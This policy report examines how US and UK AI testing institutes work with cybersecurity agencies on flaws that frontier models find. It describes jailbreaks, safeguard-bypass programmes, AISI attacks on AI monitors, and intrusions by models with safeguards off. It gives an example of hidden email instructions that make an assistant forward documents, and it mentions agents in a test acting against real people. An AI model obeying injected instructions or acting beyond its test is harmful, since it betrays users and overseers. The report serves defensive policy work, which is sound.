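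The drawback of having different partners showed in April, when Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release and gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations so that they could find and fix their own flaws. CISA was not among them, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA was using the model at the time, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. An Anthropic official said the company had briefed both CISA and Commerce on what Mythos could do. So CISA, which banks and power companies would normally ask for advice, probably knew about the model's abilities but couldn't run it.

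CISA had to wait about two months for full access to Mythos Preview. It received access around June 10 but still had no clear White House guidance on how to use the model, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That month, officials discussed making CISA the hub for scanning federal networks with Mythos, according to three sources cited in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). In July, three more unnamed people told Raphael Satter of Reuters that CISA was using Mythos to search government code for bugs. *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that almost nothing about this work was on the record.

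The delay was probably real. Several reporters described it or its end, their accounts are consistent, and CISA and Anthropic declined to comment when they could have denied it. Nobody has established the reason. Axios could not say whether the turmoil at CISA had slowed the agency or others had moved faster. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials negotiating wider civilian access, which suggests the decision was not CISA's or Anthropic's alone.

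Intelligence agencies also do not always get priority for access. In late June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). Access seems to have depended on the White House's dealings with Anthropic at least as much as on each agency's needs.

Jen Easterly, who ran CISA under President Biden, wants the agency to work directly with AI developers, cloud providers and software makers to find and fix the most serious flaws. That would give CISA and CAISI some of the same partners. But an industry source told Axios that cuts and uncertainty had made it harder for companies to know whom to share information with at CISA.

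### Measuring what a model can do, or repairing what is broken

Suppose CAISI's testers ask a model to break into a practice network, and the model gets in through a previously unknown flaw in a commercial firewall. The testers will want to know how often the model succeeds, how much help it needs and whether last year's model could have done the same. A vulnerability coordinator would treat the same event as a report about the firewall, and would need the affected version, the maker's contact address and the steps to reproduce the fault. Because the testers' job is to produce a score, they may have all of those details in their logs and never write them up.

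Rob van der Veer, who founded an AI security project at the nonprofit OWASP, told Goldman that vetting a model can expose obvious weaknesses, but models will remain fragile, so engineers should build each system "as if the model can still fail". An institute can vet models very well and still leave all of that engineering to others.

This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Nobody seems to have counted how often AI evaluations find flaws that go unreported. People also move between the two professions. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns at CAISI and stayed a few months, had spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, which runs the CVE scheme. If one appointment can bridge the difference in habits, that difference is probably not a deep cause of the separation.

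### Confidentiality and classification

Developers let an institute test unreleased models on the understanding that it will protect what it learns, which may include a working safeguard bypass, the design of a filter or the date of a product launch. If the agreement covers only the institute, its staff may need the developer's permission before telling a cybersecurity agency anything. The public knows little about the terms CAISI has negotiated, so it is hard to say how often they stop information from reaching CISA. Anthropic's choice of which organisations first received Mythos in April shows how much control a developer has over an unreleased model.

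Classification works differently, because the restriction comes from the government and binds the recipient too. An official may pass classified information only to people who hold a clearance and need it for their work. Engineers at firewall companies and part-time security staff at water utilities usually have no clearance. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, but the testing process set up in June is classified, so its results will be harder to pass to the people who repair software. It is reasonable to keep some findings secret, such as the flaws in classified US systems that Mythos reportedly found during an earlier government test, which Stanciuc mentions.

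The administration has kept secret its voluntary framework for testing models, as well as individual flaws. It finalised the framework in August but had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the national cyber director's office later declined to produce key ones, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This secrecy makes it hard for outside software makers to tell who in government would contact them about a flaw, or when.

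CAISI's public reports could once fill some of the gap, since anyone could read them without an agreement or a clearance. In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Cairncross had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that account. There is better evidence that the reports stopped than that officials told the centre to pause them. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News. The White House did not confirm the instruction, and its spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

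According to the Journal's sources, CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. If so, CISA may still receive its findings. But utilities, software makers and foreign governments, which CISA exists to help or regularly works with, lost access to them.

### The case for keeping them apart

An institute that tests unreleased models needs developers to share information they would rather keep private. Developers may be more willing to share it if the institute doesn't collect intelligence, carry out attacks or punish anyone. Outside researchers may also prefer to report a bypass to scientists than to a spy agency, especially if they live in another country.

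Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives this argument mixed support. In February the Department of War labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. CAISI sat in a different department and could reportedly keep testing Anthropic's model during the dispute, which is a real advantage of separation. But the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in the same weeks, which suggests that a developer can work with an intelligence agency when it sees a reason to.

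Separation can also protect findings from political pressure. Some critics worry that officials might alter or mute CAISI's results if the centre answers to the White House, the Associated Press reported. Others replied that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The halt in publication gives the critics the stronger case so far, but it began when CAISI was still formally an independent part of Commerce, so its formal independence did little to protect it.

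Political risk is another reason not to put everything in one agency. Trump fired CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, after Krebs publicly said the 2020 election was secure, and in April 2025 he signed a memorandum portraying Krebs as a threat to national security. A source told Axios that Trump still thinks of Krebs when he hears the agency's name. CISA lost a third of its staff in 2025, and CAISI might well have lost as large a share if it had been a branch of CISA.

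### When a government would rather keep a flaw secret

The most serious objection to close cooperation is that some agencies that defend networks also gather intelligence. An unrepaired flaw in a foreign ministry's email server lets the NSA or GCHQ read the ministry's mail, but the same software may run in a hospital at home. The agency loses this access if it tells the software's maker about the flaw, while staying quiet leaves the hospital exposed to anyone else who finds it. Officials call these competing interests "equities", and the US and British governments each have a process for weighing them.

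The White House published the charter of the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The secretariat tells the other members, and each can argue for disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, whether a patch would reach users, and what intelligence the government would lose. If they disagree, an Equities Review Board, which normally meets monthly, decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to tell the product's maker within seven business days. The board reviews any decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year.

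Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, has a seat on the board and can argue for disclosure. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, also has a seat, although the charter is six years older than CAISI. The charter excludes flaws that security researchers find and the government intends to disclose quickly. CAISI could reasonably argue that this exclusion covers flaws its testers come across.

A flaw can be exempt from the ordinary review if an agency learns of it under a non-disclosure agreement with an outside partner, because the terms may limit what the government can do with it. The agency must still report the flaw to the board's chair. An agreement between a developer and a testing body could create this exemption by accident if its drafters didn't consider third parties' software.

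The British process, as GCHQ described it in 2018, starts from the position that disclosing a flaw serves the national interest, so anyone who wants to keep one secret has to make the case. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, considers each flaw. Disputed cases go to GCHQ's Equity Board and then, if necessary, to a committee chaired by the NCSC's chief executive. GCHQ reviews every flaw it keeps at least once a year, and an independent commissioner oversees the process. The NCSC is the defensive agency, and its head therefore has great influence over the hardest cases but also works for GCHQ. In the United States, CISA can argue for disclosure from outside the intelligence agencies.

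Outsiders can't easily judge how well either process works. The first public US count, for 2023, listed 39 disclosed flaws, ten of which the board had considered in earlier years, but not how many flaws were kept secret. The process was built for numbers on that scale. A board that meets once a month can't debate the thousands of flaws that a model like Mythos finds. It would need a rule for handling most of them automatically, and the choice of rule would matter more than any single vote. These concerns apply when a government agency runs the model itself, but not when a developer's model finds a flaw and the developer goes straight to the software's maker, because the government then has no secret to keep.

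This objection applies to some partnerships much more than others. CISA does not gather foreign intelligence, so researchers have little reason to fear that it will hoard a flaw, though other agencies might ask it to delay disclosure. The NSA and the NCSC's parent agency do gather foreign intelligence. The argument for keeping CAISI apart from CISA is therefore weaker than the argument for keeping it apart from the NSA.

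### What a joint arrangement could change

Confidentiality is probably the easiest cause to remove. A testing agreement could name the cybersecurity agency as a second recipient of the findings. It could let the institute keep results about the model private but require it to report any flaw in another company's product to that company, or to a coordinator, within a few days. The developer would lose little, because the flaw isn't in its product. The agreement could also promise the agency access to the model on the same day as other government testers. Under such terms, CISA would have been entitled to access Mythos in April, although the White House could still have blocked it.

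Overcoming the difference in professional habits would take even less. One vulnerability coordinator sitting with the testers could read their logs for flaws in real software and write the reports. CISA has people who know how to do this. Whether it can lend one depends on funding, which a joint arrangement can't settle because Congress decides both sides' budgets. An agreement that relies on staff neither side has would mostly go unimplemented.

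Governments can remove the departmental divide by putting both functions in one agency. Japan placed its AI safety institute in the same agency that receives reports of software flaws. In the United States, however, a single budget cut or the dismissal of one director could damage both functions after a merger. Written duties to share information would bring most of the benefit of a merger while letting each body keep working if the other lost funding or leadership. Each body can also keep its existing legal powers, provided developers know which findings could lead to an order.

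Officials can manage classification but not eliminate it. They can give more people security clearances and write reports with an unclassified section that software makers may read. Both take time, and attackers need only a day or two to exploit a newly public flaw.

The conflict between repairing flaws and using them will last as long as governments spy through software. A government could limit it with a firm rule that any flaw found during AI safety testing is reported to the maker and never held back. It could also pair its institute with a purely defensive agency, as the United States could do with CISA. The institute would then have less expertise to draw on, because the NSA has far more people than CISA who understand how a skilled attacker would use a new model, and CAISI's testers need to work with some of them.

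## How do the UK's AI and cybersecurity bodies work together?

Britain, like the United States, keeps its AI testers and its cybersecurity agency in separate parts of government, but the two work together. AISI and the NCSC have written joint guidance since at least 2025. The NCSC also advises on the design of AISI's hardest tests, and in December 2026 the NCSC issued a national warning in response to one of those tests. Most of this cooperation is shared research and advice. They have done much less together, at least publicly, to get specific flaws fixed.

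### Disclosure programmes for safeguard bypasses

Safeguard bypasses fit badly into the CVE scheme. In September 2025, AISI and the NCSC published a joint blog post, which AISI introduced as *From bugs to bypasses*, on how much of the ordinary disclosure process could still work for such bypasses. Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI, and Kate S, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, wrote the post, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

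The post uses "safeguards" broadly. A passage quoted in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) applies the term both to changes to the model itself, such as training it to refuse, and to separate tools around it, such as classifiers. Ways to bypass these safeguards include jailbreaks, hijacking AI agents and indirect prompt injection. The post therefore treats jailbreaks and prompt injection as one problem, although the CVE scheme tends to separate them.

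The joint work started from the NCSC's Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit, its existing advice for organisations that want to receive reports of ordinary flaws. The NCSC added its own research. AISI brought its experience of testing the safeguards of advanced models and of helping to run and judge the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a competition to attack AI agents, as Rowe notes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*.

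The post covers two kinds of programme. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot will write malware if she splits the request into harmless-looking pieces. A safeguard bypass disclosure programme gives her a place and rules for reporting this. A safeguard bypass bounty programme also pays her if the finding meets its terms. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched bounty programmes, and the two bodies thought such programmes could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release. They also hoped the programmes would encourage responsible disclosure and give researchers practice.

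Their principles for a good programme are fairly simple:

- The developer should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- It should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders.
- It should make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

The first and third principles address problems that CERT/CC had with the eight-company bypass. A published scope would settle in advance what counts as a valid report, and a developer is more likely to reproduce a bypass from a copy of the exact conversation than from a description. The second principle saves money and time, because a company that skips its own review will pay outside researchers to find flaws its staff could have found quickly.

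AISI and the NCSC warned that sorting and managing the reports can take a lot of work, and that a developer needs mature security management first, or it may mishandle the bypasses that people report. Bypass reports are harder to sort than ordinary bug reports, because a hundred of them may describe different wordings of one trick or several separate weaknesses. The two bodies also said that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer, and Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, similarly told Rowe that "disclosure on its own is not enough".

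The post left the hardest questions open: how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where people will use the model, how companies could handle attacks that work on several firms' models, and how public the programmes should be. The same questions limit the CVE scheme, so the post is better read as advice to individual developers than as a replacement for a shared system.

Nearly a year later, the advice had not solved the problem. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about bypasses, though they thought companies could usually fix a bypass once they knew of it. That may be true of individual bypasses, but fixing them one at a time does little against a method that can produce more. AISI had introduced such a method in February 2026,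 an automated technique that generates "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems.

### What AISI tells the developers

AISI doesn't need a public programme to report a bypass because it works directly with the largest developers. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which AISI's specialists look for weaknesses and help the companies strengthen their safeguards. CAISI does similar work with the same companies.

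The companies gave the testers tools and details of their safeguards that are not public. This makes the search for weaknesses much more efficient. An outsider attacking a chatbot sees only a refusal and has to guess whether it came from the model or a separate filter. A tester who knows how the layers fit together can attack each one and tell the developer which failed.

Generally, the testers attack the safeguards and privately report what got through, and the developer changes the model or its filters. Someone then has to attack the safeguards again, in case the fix blocks only the wording in the report. OpenAI does some of this checking itself. For GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in 2026, it describes a programme of internal and external bypass testing and repair, and it retests the model against bypasses found in earlier periods. Retesting can catch an old weakness that returns after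 retraining, but it can't rule out new ones.

AISI has since widened this work. It extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and agreed in May 2026 to work with Microsoft on areas including testing safeguards. In July, according to AISI's list of its work, it published early lessons from attacks on the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their models.

This work deals with live weaknesses, often in products that millions of people use, but AISI does it mainly with developers and its American counterpart, CAISI. In its account of the collaborations, AISI credits CAISI and the companies and does not mention the NCSC. That division of work is reasonable for a pure bypass, which only the developer can repair. It would work less well if the testers broke into the software around the model, because the NCSC knows more about that software and other companies may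 run the same code.

### The Zero Energy test

The NCSC's role is clearer in AISI's tests of hacking ability. AISI runs many of these on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

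AISI built a cyber range called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The range took five months to design, build and secure. It represents the office network of a fictional firm that produces sensitive commercial research, and it follows many of the practices that defenders recommend. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no weak path planted for the model to find, so a model could succeed only by finding a route that the designers had missed.

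AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The two newer ones got in every time a run finished.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of infrastructure problems. The fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI also said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability.

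The test conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. The models ran with safeguards off, so the results measure what they can do. That is the right measure for a government worried about stolen or openly released models, but it overstates the risk from ordinary accounts. No security team was watching the network or responding, so the test provides little evidence of whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do harm in a live network. The range also had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most company networks, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains. A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials.

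The absence of defenders seems the most important of these limits. A competent security team would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour attack. But many organisations have nobody watching overnight, and AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". The comparison between models is also more reliable than the absolute result, because an older OpenAI model failed every attempt on the same range.

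### From a test result to a national warning

For this test, the link between AISI's work and the NCSC's advice is documented. On December 1, the day AISI published its findings, Peter Haigh of the NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk. The NCSC probably saw the findings beforehand, since it responded the same day.

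The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that do not meet Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It expected such attacks to be detectable. It also said the test was not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today.

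AISI's work also suggests that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, so the NCSC expects similar hacking ability to reach open models during 2027. AISI had earlier estimated the gap at four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can restore them, so testing with safeguards off will then reflect the real threat much better.

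The test changed the urgency of the NCSC's advice more than its content. The agency asked organisations to take systems off the internet where possible, patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)" and replace old systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor. It acknowledged that none of this was new, but AISI's work gave it a reason to urge organisations to act sooner and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

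The evidence of coordination is less clear in an earlier case. In April 2026 the government sent business leaders an open letter about AI and cyber risk, and its announcement cited AISI's analysis of Mythos. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the open letter coincided with a letter in the Financial Times from the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne. The timing makes it likely that AISI's findings also shaped Horne's letter, but this is an inference.

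The NCSC had also been preparing organisations for the flaws that AI would find in their software. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, expected a "forced correction" of the technical debt that software makers had built up through years of shortcuts. Computer Weekly reported that he urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across everything they run. AISI and the NCSC had jointly written a post on how defenders can use AI, including to harden systems and detect threats. AISI introduced the post in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

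In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. In early November, Horne said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. He warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts had still not observed a matching increase in exploitation, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

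Three weeks later the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using frameworks that security professionals built to test their own defences, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. These tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but they are noisy and therefore fairly easy to detect.

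The two November statements may describe different things, though they look contradictory. The patch wave involves newly discovered flaws, while the attackers in the later report used only familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces. The NCSC thought standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. If this reading is right, AI had by then made old mistakes more harmful, but the feared wave of attacks through newly discovered flaws had not clearly arrived.

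The November report also rests on a different kind of evidence from the December warning. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote it with an incident handler and a data scientist, using attacks that organisations had reported. Martin's account mentions no contribution from AISI, and the report would not have needed one. Incident handlers see what attackers are doing now, often with models well behind the best, while AISI sees what the newest models could do if nobody restrained them. The NCSC needs both kinds of evidence, because in the autumn of 2026 it would have been too complacent if it had relied only on incident reports, and might have told organisations to prepare for the wrong attacks if it had relied only on AISI's findings.

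### Agreements with Australia and Germany

AISI's agreements abroad are about research. In May 2026 it agreed with Australia's new AI Safety Institute to share insights into what AI models can do, study emerging risks together and develop good testing practice. The memorandum also provides for staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the risks were growing "particularly in areas like cybersecurity". Cyber risk is therefore one reason for the agreement, but none of the commitments ITPro lists involves sharing information about software flaws.

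Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on June 30. AISI summarises it as a commitment to work together on developing advanced AI safely and on rigorously understanding and managing its risks. The summary does not specifically mention cyber risk. Both documents should help the countries compare test results, which is useful because a model's score depends heavily on the tester's tools and effort. AISI's cooperation with the United States has produced more on cyber, including a joint assessment in July of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

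If AISI learned of a serious flaw in software that Australian hospitals use, the research agreement would put it in touch with the wrong people. AISI could reach the right ones faster through the NCSC, which already works with foreign cybersecurity agencies. For handling such flaws, AISI's relationship with the NCSC is therefore more important than any of its own foreign partnerships.

### Flaws in real systems

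The closest thing to joint handling of live vulnerabilities is a pilot led by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* also names AISI as a partner. During the pilot, teams at a series of hackathons used advanced models to examine public government code repositories and found vulnerabilities.

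The pilot went further than AISI's tests. In *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), DSIT and the NCSC cite AISI's evaluations as evidence that models are improving very quickly at cyber tasks, but add that testing in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the government was finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*.

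Government code is the easy case, though, because the government owns it. Nobody has to trace a maker, negotiate an embargo or persuade a company that the flaw is real. The repositories are public, which adds some urgency because an attacker can run the same search with a similar model. A flaw in a commercial firewall or a shared open-source library would need every step of ordinary disclosure, which the pilot did not test.

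AISI's engineers have also used AI models to find misconfigurations in the cloud infrastructure AISI uses for research, in an exercise it described in July 2026. The methods that took more human effort gave clearer and more useful results. AISI directed other defenders to the NCSC's ten questions about using AI to find vulnerabilities, so that they would be ready to deal with what they found. Here the NCSC's experience with repair informed AISI's advice, the reverse of what happened in December. The advice also repeats much the same warning that the two bodies gave about bounties in 2025, that finding flaws faster is of little use to an organisation that can't fix them.

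The British partnership is well developed in shared research. It also has a working route from test results to public warnings, which the United States lost when CAISI stopped publishing. Its handling of live flaws is still limited. The two bodies have worked on flaws in the government's own code, and AISI reports bypasses to developers, but there seems to be no public procedure for when an AISI test finds an unknown flaw in another company's product.

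Zero Energy makes that gap more pressing. An attack route that nobody planted may depend on a misconfigured setting in the range, which matters only to AISI, or on an unknown flaw in a commercial product, which matters to every customer. In July 2026, AI agents in another AISI test acted against real people and organisations, so tests and live incidents are less clearly separate than they once seemed.

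The NCSC is the obvious body to take such a report to a software maker, since it has the contacts and experience. But it is part of GCHQ, and a flaw AISI passed to it could in principle come before the panel that decides whether the government should keep a flaw secret for intelligence use. AISI could avoid this by telling the maker no later than it tells the NCSC. That would also reassure developers who let AISI test their models but do not want the results to help GCHQ hack into systems.

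## How has the US tried to link AI testing with cyber defence?

The US government has relied more on top-down plans and orders to link AI testing with cyber defence than Britain, where the AI testers and the cybersecurity agency came together mainly by working on the same tests and advice. Between November 2024 and October 2026, the US set up or proposed five such links. The US AI testers led the earliest, but by June 2026 the agencies in charge were only required to consult NIST, the testers' parent body. CISA kept a leading role for longer, but was not included when the White House named a new AI task force in October.

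| | Who led? | AI testers' part | CISA's part | What information was meant to move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS taskforce, November 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | Leader | Member | Test methods and results, between agencies |
| Collaboration playbook, January 2025 | CISA | No set role | Leader | Reports of attacks and flaws, from companies to CISA and on to others at risk |
| AI-ISAC, proposed July 2025 | Homeland Security | Partner | Planning it for Homeland Security | Threat warnings, between AI companies, government and infrastructure operators |
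| Executive Order 14409, section 3, June 2026 | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted through NIST | Joint leader | Unreleased models, from developers to government, and assessments back to developers |
| White House task force, October 2026 | Director of national intelligence | None announced | None announced | Advice to the president, and reports from developers and infrastructure operators |

### The TRAINS taskforce

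In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The institute chaired the taskforce, whose first members came from the Department of Defense, including the NSA; the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health.

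TRAINS let a small institute draw on outside expertise. To find out whether a model could help someone disable a power grid, testers need to know how grids fail, and CISA and the national laboratories employ people who know this. Members were to share their knowledge and equipment, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and simulated attacks. The work would cover nuclear, chemical and biological dangers as well as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

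In return, the institute could offer early access to models under the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed that August. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

Information was therefore meant to move in both directions, but only inside government. The announcement included no plan for handling flaws that tests might find in commercial products, even though CISA was a member and could have reported them to the makers. Outsiders can't easily judge what TRAINS achieved, since its most important findings would be secret. It gave the AI testers the role of convening this work and the security agencies the role of contributing to it, but Executive Order 14409 later reversed those roles.

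### CISA's playbook for reporting attacks on AI

CISA's own first attempt was a voluntary playbook for companies whose AI systems were under attack, published on January 14, 2025, six days before President Trump took office. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how firms that develop, sell or use AI can report incidents and vulnerabilities to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the agency's standing partnership with industry and other governments.

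Suppose a firm sells an AI assistant that reads employees' email. Its engineers discover that someone is sending messages with hidden instructions, and that the assistant responds by forwarding documents to an outside address. If the firm belongs to the JCDC, it can email a report, or use CISA's encrypted web form and then let its JCDC contact know. Firms outside the partnership can write to the same email address. CISA provides a checklist but accepts incomplete reports. Among other things, it asks for:

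- whether the attack succeeded, how sure the firm is, and whether it saw the attack itself or heard about it from someone else
- a CVE number, if the flaw has one
- the model's name, version, architecture and source, and the software and outside systems connected to it
- the hostile prompt, together with the model's response
- who suffered harm, and what the firm has done about it, such as returning to an earlier version of the model

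This form suits AI flaws better than an ordinary CVE record. The eight-company bypass was hard to reproduce, and having the exact prompt and model version would have helped. The list of connected systems also matters because the same hidden instruction does far more damage if the assistant can send emails than if it can only summarise them.

A working demonstration of a flaw that few people know about should go through CISA's separate vulnerability reporting page, where it can enter the normal disclosure process. CISA doesn't want these demonstrations circulating among partners by email.

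CISA then sorts the report, checks it, combines it with others and removes identifying details. It may warn other companies, notify victims, help disrupt the attacker's infrastructure or publish advice. Colour labels from the Traffic Light Protocol show recipients how widely they may share the information. In the example, another firm with a similar assistant could receive the hidden instruction from CISA and block it without learning which competitor had reported it.

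Companies are often reluctant to report because the report might later be used against them. The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce that risk. If a company meets the law's conditions, it keeps its legal privilege and its rights in proprietary information. The public can't obtain the report through freedom of information requests, and regulators can't use it in enforcement. Companies that share information through the Department of Homeland Security's official process are also protected from liability.

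But the law covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Indicators include methods of defeating a security control, which the law defines as one meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system. The email attack should qualify because it steals documents. A prompt that persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent probably does not, because it doesn't harm the computer system, so a developer that reported it couldn't count on the law's protections. The CVE definition of a vulnerability causes much the same difficulty in classifying such prompts.

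The playbook also excludes AI safety. In its fact sheet, CISA lists risks to human life, health, property or the environment as examples and tells companies to handle them through their own procedures, without directing them to the AI Safety Institute. This boundary is hard to apply. If an attacker hijacks an AI agent that helps run a water plant, the event is both a cyber incident and a danger to people's health. CISA would presumably want to hear about it, but the exclusion makes it unclear how much a company should report about the health danger.

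The playbook was well designed for an agency with enough staff to run it. But companies did not have to use it, and later cuts left CISA with fewer people to handle reports.

### The proposed AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a more permanent channel, an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. An ISAC lets organisations in one sector, such as banking or water, warn each other about attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI centre would be the first for a technology instead of a sector, because officials thought AI threats affected every sector. AI companies could use it to compare what they were seeing and brief the government, which could then alert hospitals or utilities to new malware or to a weakness in a model.

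Under the plan, Homeland Security would lead the centre, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The plan also made CAISI the lead for evaluating the national security risks of frontier models, and called for changes to CISA's incident-response playbooks so that federal security chiefs would consult CAISI where appropriate. This was the closest the United States had come, at least in writing, to making CAISI and CISA regular partners.

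The centre made slow progress. On February 3, 2026, more than six months after the plan, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that a draft memo was still going through the agencies concerned. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quoted him as calling it "pre-decisional", with several options open and no known date for completion. Officials were still working out how government and industry would share leadership.

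Andersen reasonably explained that he was taking time because he did not want to duplicate what companies already had, or to build something so unsuitable that the industry would later set up "a separate, parallel group". CISA was also replacing the 2006 framework for meetings between officials and infrastructure operators, which had never explicitly covered cybersecurity. The replacement would let CISA convene groups on particular topics, so an AI-ISAC could presumably work better once that framework was in place.

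In June, however, Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse for software flaws under the Treasury and did not mention the AI-ISAC. The two would overlap, but an ISAC would also carry warnings about phishing or malware that involve no new flaw. The order neither cancelled the proposed centre nor gave it a deadline. AI companies could still use CISA's playbook to share threat warnings, but the White House had shifted its attention to the clearinghouse, which had a different leader.

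### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Its two main sections cover defending American networks (section 2) and testing advanced models before release (section 3). A shorter section directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

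Section 2 sets mostly 30-day deadlines. It requires the bodies responsible for military and other national security systems to prioritise defending those systems. CISA must issue directives to protect civilian federal systems, expand programmes that support AI-enabled defence, and help states and infrastructure operators obtain security tools. These operators include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which may also get access to the most capable models "where appropriate". Other provisions cover the clearinghouse, grants for AI that detects vulnerabilities, and the hiring of security specialists.

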